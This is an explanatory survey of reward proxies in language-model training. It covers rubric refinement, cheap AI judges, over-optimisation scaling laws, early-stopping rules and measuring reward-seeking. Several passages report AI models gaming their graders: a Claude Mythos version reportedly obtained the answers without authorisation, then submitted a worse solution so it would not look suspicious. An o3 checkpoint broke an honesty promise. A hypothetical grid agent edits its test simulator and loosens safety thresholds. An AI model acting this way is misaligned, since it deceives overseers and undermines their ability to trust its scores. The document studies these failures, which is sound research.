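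Zhang and colleagues automated this step in *Chasing the Tail*. GPT-4.1 compared two high-scoring answers, identified what distinguished them, and added or revised criteria accordingly. The researchers varied the quality and number of the answers it compared, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each version of the rubrics. The table shows the results for health questions. The win rate compares each trained model with a version that its developer had already trained to reason and follow instructions.

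| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Strong and varied answers also helped on general and financial questions. In long training runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, which probably favours the method, but the overall trend was the same on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics.

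Even the refined rubrics often failed to separate two strong answers. On pairs of answers from the stronger 8-billion-parameter model, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best refined ones 49.2%. These figures count ties as errors, so the rubrics were not necessarily worse than guessing.

### Rewriting the question

Some questions are too vague for a good rubric. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how much testosterone is safe for men. A simple rewrite narrowed the question to the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the criteria required the exact figure and a mention of the guideline. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so a method like GRPO would have had nothing to learn from.

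QUBRIC first collects answers from several strong models and extracts the key points. It then builds a scenario in which those points matter. In the testosterone example, a sports doctor sees a reading of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. Good answers should consider natural causes as well as drugs. On ten of the 13 criteria for this version, some sample answers passed and others failed. QUBRIC also keeps only questions that the model passes between 20% and 50% of the time before training.

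The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 rewritten questions. Its score on difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. Rewriting the questions without the key points raised it to 73.6. The average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, although the model had not trained on those subjects. Its ability to follow strict formatting instructions declined slightly.

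QUBRIC makes training questions easier to judge, but users will still ask vague ones. The Arena-Hard result suggests that what the model learns carries over to some questions that nobody has rewritten. It doesn't show whether the model handles the original testosterone question well, for instance by asking why the person wants to know.

### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Grading every answer with a leading model is expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheaper judges would be good enough. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions. They screened 52 possible judges and used 12 in training. Three leading models provided the reference judgements and graded the results.

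The table shows seven of the judges, with the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary and hard HealthBench questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's "yes" verdicts that match the reference with the share of the reference's "yes" verdicts that the judge also gives.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judges | Score after training |
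|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B (judging itself) | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

Agreement did not reliably identify the best judge. Gemma 4 26B came within 0.01 of the best result on average across the three subjects. Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost about $0.45 with Gemma, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 under the more careful procedure the researchers used for reference grading. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the study did not systematically repeat its training runs and tested the models on only 140 HealthBench questions.

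The title may suggest more than the results support, because the cheap judges that succeeded were fairly accurate. LFM2 24B was right only about half the time on the hard questions, and using it as the judge ruined the smallest model, whose average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B also failed when it judged itself, and the researchers could not determine why. Self-judging can work, since Motwani and colleagues got good results with a frozen copy of a smaller Qwen3 model. But the studies used different criteria and training set-ups, and neither shows why the results differed.

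Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with their panel on 83% of medical criteria, about as often as some of the successful judges here, yet training with it led to growing exploitation. Longer training may explain the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench score with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas Plesner and colleagues' HealthBench runs lasted only about 100 steps. Plesner and colleagues' study also had no dedicated test for reward hacking, and one warning sign was that answers to the legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000.

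The kind of error also matters, and an agreement score doesn't show it. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from those that a model can learn to trigger. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, randomly flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions only reduced a model's mathematics score from 75.9% to 72.0%, though some models tolerate far fewer errors. An error that a model can trigger gives it an easier way to earn reward than solving the problem. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

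For purely random errors, a simple formula describes the strength of the remaining signal:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.7, so the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is 70% of what a perfect judge would give. At J = 0, the reward carries no information about which answers are right, and below zero it favours wrong answers. But the formula treats all errors as equally hard to exploit. In a check against human judgements for *QUBRIC*, one AI judge wrongly accepted 25 of 100 cases and wrongly rejected none, while another wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 13. The lenient judge would probably be riskier for training, because a model can learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

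### Does learning carry over between checkable and open-ended tasks?

If training on mathematics also made a model a better adviser, developers would depend less on judges. Comparisons between methods usually change both the questions and the reward, so they can't show which one matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions at a time, using mathematics, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either an answer checker or a reward model that never saw the correct answers, with no KL penalty.

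The table shows four of the results, in per cent. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests coding. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the model's open-ended answers with those of another model.

| Questions and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
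| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with an exact checker, except on the hardest competition problems. Training on mathematics improved chat, but much less than training on chat did. Replacing the checker with a reward model made little difference to chat when the questions were still about mathematics. Open-ended answers improved most when training combined open-ended questions with a reward that covered more than the final answer.

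Longer answers don't explain the whole difference. After adjustment for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 62.8 for the model trained on mathematics with a checker. A second AI judge gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. Much of the gain in mathematics probably came from drawing out abilities the model already had from pretraining, since training on only 1,000 chat questions raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4.

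Reward models are not always this dependable. When *QUBRIC* trained its larger model with a reward model from the same family, the model's answers quickly grew past the benchmarks' length limits, and its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought the score back to 71.4, barely higher than before training.

Two studies found that training can work well without the most accurate checker available. Plesner and colleagues got strong results from inexpensive judges, and Yin and colleagues nearly matched an exact mathematics checker with a reward model that had no access to the answers. Reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters also did about as well as one with 8 billion on Arena-Hard, but worse on AlpacaEval 2. Both studies also show that a reward has to carry information about the quality people want. An almost random judge can ruin a model,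 and an exact check of mathematical answers is a poor measure of whether advice is clear or tactful.

The evidence comes from small models. Plesner and colleagues tested models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on health questions, and tested only the largest on law and finance. Yin and colleagues used models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science, coding and chat, with a single reply to each question and no extended reasoning. Neither study covers tasks in which an agent takes many steps, and both rely on AI judges to rate open-ended answers. A larger model could learn more from an imperfect reward, but it might also be better at finding the judge's mistakes.

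## When should training stop if the measure is only a proxy?

If a reward model is faulty, the reward can keep rising on new questions while the answers get worse, so a validation set can't reveal the fault. Developers need an estimate of how far they can trust the proxy, or a second measure that training doesn't directly raise.

### A rise, a peak and a fall

Researchers had often noticed this effect in language models, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

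Gao and colleagues then trained a GPT-3 model to score well with each proxy, and scored the same answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, and R is the improvement over the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the strength of a KL penalty.)

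If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the slope of the curve is 0.5 − 0.5 ln d, which is zero when ln d = 1. The curve therefore peaks at d = e, or about 2.72, where the KL divergence is about 7.4.

| KL divergence | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 0 |

Beyond a divergence of 54.6, the trained model is worse than the one it started from. The top of the curve is fairly flat, so stopping at any divergence between 4 and 16 gives at least 90% of the best possible improvement. But the peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak would be at a divergence of about 20.

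Gao and colleagues found that α was almost the same for reward models of every size, while β changed smoothly with size. Someone who has measured several small reward models can therefore predict the peak for a larger one. They also studied *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They derived the formula for that method, d(α − βd), from data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

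### Why does the score fall instead of levelling off?

The simplest explanation would be random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score only one point above average, because the other point is luck. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

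This kind of noise can therefore explain disappointing gains, but not a fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution, such as one with rare but extreme errors, or something else causes the fall. One possibility is that training leads the model to write answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, and that the reward model's errors on such answers systematically favour bad ones.

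### What has later work confirmed or changed?

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

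Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons gave a higher peak, but they found no simple rule for how much higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given question. Two limits then apply to the average gain in quality:

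- A model that has moved a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Choosing the best of these gains at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however far training goes.

The lower of the two limits applies, so a KL divergence above ln(1 + 2pM) can't raise the maximum gain. If p is 1%, this threshold is 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only slightly more training and raises the maximum gain by about 14%.

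Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve based on √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten settings, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for either curve. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

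### Why the path turns a corner

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation and derive a stopping rule from it. They study small artificial worlds, such as a grid in which an agent moves from square to square. The explanation has four parts:

1. A list of numbers describes how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each way of behaving is therefore a point in a space with many dimensions.
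2. The total reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the reward for each action. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space, and moving in that direction increases the total.
3. The rules of the world limit which frequencies are possible. The possible points fill a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, like a cut gemstone.
4. The true reward and the proxy define two directions, with an angle θ between them. If θ is 0°, they rank all behaviour identically. If it is less than 90°, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

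Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. It can't go through the face, so it turns and follows it in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, then turns again at the next face. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance, and the true reward may begin to fall.

Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 40°, and the path has three straight parts. The table shows the gain per unit of distance on each part. It has two columns because the true reward could lie on either side of the proxy.

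| Part of the path | Angle from the proxy's direction | Proxy gain | True gain if the path turns away from the true reward | True gain if the path turns towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Second | 30° | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Third | 60° | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.94 |

A developer can see only the proxy gain. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this is enough for a safe stopping rule, provided the developer knows an upper limit for θ. The rule is to stop before the first part of the path where

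(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

In the example, the length is 1 and sin 40° is 0.64. The second part passes because 0.87 is above 0.64, but the third fails, so training stops at the second corner. The sine appears because the true reward can fall only when the path's angle from the proxy and θ add up to more than 90°, which happens exactly when the proxy gain falls below sin θ.

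The last column shows how much true reward we can lose by being this cautious. If the path were turning towards the true reward, the third part would have brought a true gain of 0.94 per unit of distance, and we would have missed it by following the rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small worlds, true rewards and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. In the rest, the true reward was highest at the end of training, so stopping early could only lose reward. The rule makes most sense where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

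The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated their worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models. The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model. Nobody can list how often the model would write every possible text, although a developer could estimate some frequencies from samples. The developer would also need an upper limit for θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating by comparing the proxy with a better but expensive measure, such as expert judgement. If θ is actually larger than this limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

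### Fixed step counts

Developers often decide the number of training steps in advance. This makes costs predictable and allows fair comparisons between methods, but the best model may come before the last step, as it did in one of the rubric studies.

*Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of training that developers often combine: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and on-policy distillation (OPD). In OPD, a "student" model writes its own answers, and training moves its prediction for each token closer to that of a "teacher" model. The paper usually compares distilled models at step 200. Its main experiments used a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 14 billion, and measured accuracy as an average over six mathematics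 benchmarks and one science benchmark.

In one experiment, a student model first improved through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). During distillation, its accuracy then fell from 38.5% to 28.4%, even though its predictions kept getting closer to the teacher's. Closeness to the teacher was the training objective, but it had stopped being a good proxy for accuracy. A developer who saved and tested checkpoints could at least have kept the pre-distillation model.

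The study also examined how long to fine-tune a student on worked examples before distillation. With 25 steps of fine-tuning, the student reached 30.9% after distillation. With 75 to 150 steps, it reached 35.1% to 35.4%, and more fine-tuning brought little further benefit. The validation loss first levelled off near step 100, so it would have been a useful signal to stop. Acikgoz and colleagues noticed this match after the experiments, in one pairing of models. They recommend checking at the plateau whether more fine-tuning still helps the next stage.

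### KL limits

Developers can also stop when the model reaches a set KL divergence from its starting point, or use a KL penalty to slow its movement away from that point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

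A limit on divergence that works in one experiment may be useful in a similar one. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence when trained against the same reward model. But limits do not carry over between training methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a model are unrelated to the reward.

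A small average divergence can also hide a large change on rare questions. Suppose that, on one question in 1,000, a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. If training raises this to 100%, the divergence on those questions is ln 100, or about 4.6. Averaged over all questions, it is only 0.0046, far below a typical limit. A KL limit therefore restricts the total amount of change but doesn't ensure that a particular change is safe.

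### Stopping when a separate score falls

A more direct approach is to test the model regularly with a measure that isn't part of the reward. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for cloud services where many customers train models on shared chips. It ends a run when the evaluation score has fallen at two checks in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. This is essentially Prechelt's UP2 rule from 1998, applied to a test of quality instead of validation error.

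Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop in a simulator, with 200 training jobs at a time. In the main test, 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains against a model of people's preferences. The simulator made quality peak and then decline in about 60% of those runs. In the rest, quality improved until the end, apart from some noise. The table compares three rules.

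| Rule | Declining runs it stopped | Healthy jobs it stopped | Stopped runs that were really declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every such run halfway | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |

EvalStop reduced the computing time spent on runs past their peak by about 22%. The training loss was a poor signal because it levelled off at about the same time in declining and healthy runs. The plateau in Acikgoz and colleagues' study was more useful because it showed when more copying of examples stops helping, which is easier to determine.

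The 1.5% may slightly understate EvalStop's error rate on healthy reinforcement learning runs. The rule that stops every reinforcement learning run halfway stopped only 64.5% of the healthy jobs in the table, which suggests that the rest were other kinds of training. EvalStop seldom interrupts those. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, its error rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

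EvalStop saved more computing time when tests were frequent. It avoided 24% of the planned computing time with a test after every 5% of the run, but less than 1% with a test after every 30%, because few tests remained after the score peaked. For the same reason, a rule that waited for the score to fall four times in a row hardly ever stopped a run.

Real runs may be harder to classify than the simulated ones. Suppose a run has levelled off and its score changes only through random noise. Over six tests, there is about a 52% chance that the score falls twice in a row. Stopping then does little harm if the run has finished improving, but a rule based on two falls could just as easily stop a run that has only paused before improving further. The simulator also assumes that the evaluation score follows true quality, apart from noise. The 98% therefore describes how well EvalStop recognises a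 falling score, and would not apply to runs where the evaluation is wrong.

### What protects the second measure?

A held-out evaluation is also a proxy. In the experiments on over-optimisation, the gold scores came from AI models, which may share some of the faults of the models they judged.

The main protection is that training optimises much less for a measure that developers use only to decide when to stop. Reinforcement learning may adjust a model after scoring hundreds of thousands of answers, while choosing among 20 checkpoints uses only 20 evaluation results. Choosing the highest score still favours lucky results. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a random error of one point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A final test on new questions would correct this. Like a validation set, the evaluation also becomes less reliable with repeated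 use.

Testing on new questions doesn't help if the evaluation has the same flaws as the reward. If a reward model and an AI judge both score long answers higher, both scores will rise as the answers get longer, whether or not they get better. An evaluation is more useful for deciding when to stop if it is likely to fail in different ways from the reward, as when people check the facts in answers that an AI judge has scored for completeness.

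A model's behaviour can also undermine the evaluation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model, in training or in a later evaluation. The paper describes a model that had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. The model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Someone who looked only at the answer would have counted it as evidence that the model put users first.

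Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A rule that stops training when the score falls would not detect either problem.

### How can anyone measure reward-seeking?

Whenever a grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to please the grader behaves identically to one that aims to help users. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that each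 copy then adopts the style it believes the grader prefers.

To check the method, researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

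| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promises at a rate close to 87% before it had read any of the invented documents, and it largely stopped when it came to believe that the grader valued honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over other parties also rose on average during the run, though more clearly in some evaluations than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

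The results may not hold for other models. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The two models differ in many ways, including their training, so both results could be correct. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

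### What might varied training teach?

A common remedy for a faulty proxy is to train on more varied tasks. If a cleaning robot has learned to hide clutter in cupboards, its developers can add houses in which the reward also counts clutter in the cupboards. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well in every new environment, so the added variety doesn't penalise reward-seeking.

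*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This might happen because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well in many environments.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each update makes a strategy 1% more common if it helps on that task. A skill that helps on only one kind of task is boosted ten times and becomes about 1.1 times as common. A general strategy that helps on every kind is boosted 1,000 times and becomes about 21,000 times as common. Even if the general strategy started out 10,000 times rarer than the narrow skill, it would end up almost twice as common. With only one kind of task, both would grow equally, and the general strategy would stay 10,000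 times rarer. Real training would favour the general strategy less strongly, because a model can be rewarded only for strategies it tries.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

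Arguments about which traits spread during training have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for testing these arguments with measurements. It describes the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning.

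The argument that varied training favours reward-seeking also applies to every other skill that transfers well, including ones developers want, such as arithmetic and careful reading. Trying to do what the user intends also transfers well, and it earns as much reward as pleasing the grader wherever the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders make mistakes that a model can predict, so better graders should reduce that advantage even if training is just as varied. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that, instead of seeking reward, such a model might have one of several similar motivations, with different risks.

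General-purpose systems need varied training, and a reward-seeking model's evaluation scores may keep rising, which makes it harder to choose when to stop. Developers could repeat Højmark and colleagues' test on several checkpoints and treat growing sensitivity to the grader as a reason to stop or to change the rewards. Each test requires training at least two extra copies of the model, and developers would still have to decide how much sensitivity is acceptable. In the o3 run, stopping at the early checkpoint would have avoided much of the increase, but it would also have given up the abilities that the rest of the run was meant to add.

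## Could a complete objective for a general system be written down?

A complete objective would always give better outcomes higher scores, so developers could train a system without worrying that the score might diverge from the goal. Two recent papers argue that such an objective is unattainable for general-purpose systems. One calculates how much information a safe objective would have to contain. The other argues that every objective will score some outcomes incorrectly, and that training would not produce a model that fully satisfied its objective anyway.

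*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a simpler argument, that nobody can specify a complete utility function (a formula that gives every outcome a value) because realistic decisions depend on a vast number of interacting variables. With 300 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to judge one by one. But a short rule can score a huge number of cases. For example, counting the ones scores all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. The harder question is whether human values are regular enough for people to write or teach them as a rule.

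### A designer, an agent and an unknown world

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this question with a mathematical model:

1. An outcome is everything that happens as a result of the agent's behaviour. The true reward r\* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1.
2. The designer can't write down r\*, so they give the agent a proxy reward r̂. They fix it before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.
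3. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the behaviour that maximises the expected proxy reward.

Both rewards depend only on outcomes, which makes them *consequentialist*. The results don't cover objectives that score actions directly, for example by how closely they imitate a person's.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected result below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result of behaviour chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward that contains no information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world into something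 unrecognisable. The model is meant for cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it.

Their practical example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

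### The lower bound

Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy can keep the expected result at or above the threshold only if

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(v ‖ q)

- I(r\*; r̂) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward.
- v is the safety threshold.
- q is a baseline, equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.
- p is the *attainability*. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knew its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be real. Then p is the largest of these averages.

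The *KL factor* is v · log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)), where v is the threshold and q is the baseline. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, it is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | Less than one byte |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 0.3 terabytes |

To see why the bound divides by attainability, suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in every group. Raising the average value of the pick from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits altogether.

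Even 0.3 terabytes fits on a laptop, but people would have to supply the information. A choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so collecting all 2.3 trillion bits this way would require about 290 answers from every person on Earth. Ordinary text also contains information about what people want, though nobody knows how many bits of it would count.

The bound is so large because attainability is low. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the KL factor only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits, while lowering attainability by the same factor of 10,000 multiplies the bound by 10,000. If a chatbot has to answer one known question and the outcome is its answer, every outcome is attainable and the minimum is 2.3 bits. The bound matters more for an agent whose results depend on years of unforeseeable events.

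Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the grid agent, saying that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor depends on how hard it is to identify *some* safe outcome, which can take far less information than describing one in full. If a quarter of all 20-bit strings were safe, two bits would be enough to identify a safe one, although writing it down takes 20. The terabyte estimate therefore requires safe outcomes to be extremely rare.

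### What if one judgement covers many outcomes?

The first theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned a blackout at 3:00 is bad would then know nothing more about a blackout at 3:01. Real preferences about similar outcomes are related, and reward models are useful because they can generalize from some answers to others.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable *group*. If the agent has a 50% chance of being able to reach some outcome in a particular group, the minimum drops to 4.7 bits.

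They reply that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same circumstances. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are always attainable together, the chance that at least one is attainable is also one in a million, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, that chance rises to about one in a thousand, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits.

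For the grid agent, the second case seems closer to the truth. No agent can ensure one exact sequence of weather, repairs and customer requests, but a competent one can often bring about *some* sequence in which the lights stay on. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. The theorem shows that a safe objective would be prohibitively large if human values had very little usable pattern, but not that they have so little.

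The bound is also only a minimum. A proxy with enough information could still be unsafe if the information were about the wrong outcomes.

### Can an incomplete objective still be useful?

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". With a KL penalty, as in language model training, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better expected result than the contemporary value. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and ways of behaving, and that some equally promising starting behaviours may turn out better than others.

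Suppose an agent starts by choosing at random among a million and one strategies. Half a million have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.7, and another half a million have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.5. The last strategy exploits a loophole and has a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −1. The penalised agent chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^(λ · proxy score), where λ is the strength of optimisation.

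| λ | Probability of the loophole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 71% | −0.50 |
| 10 | 99.9% | −1.00 |

Moderate optimisation helps because the proxy is accurate for almost every strategy. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and optimisation strength exist, but gives no way to find them without knowing the true values.

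In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when pursuing an incomplete objective is worse than leaving things alone. He studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the objective, called a proxy, leaves out some features that people value. Improving one feature uses resources that could have gone to others, so maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

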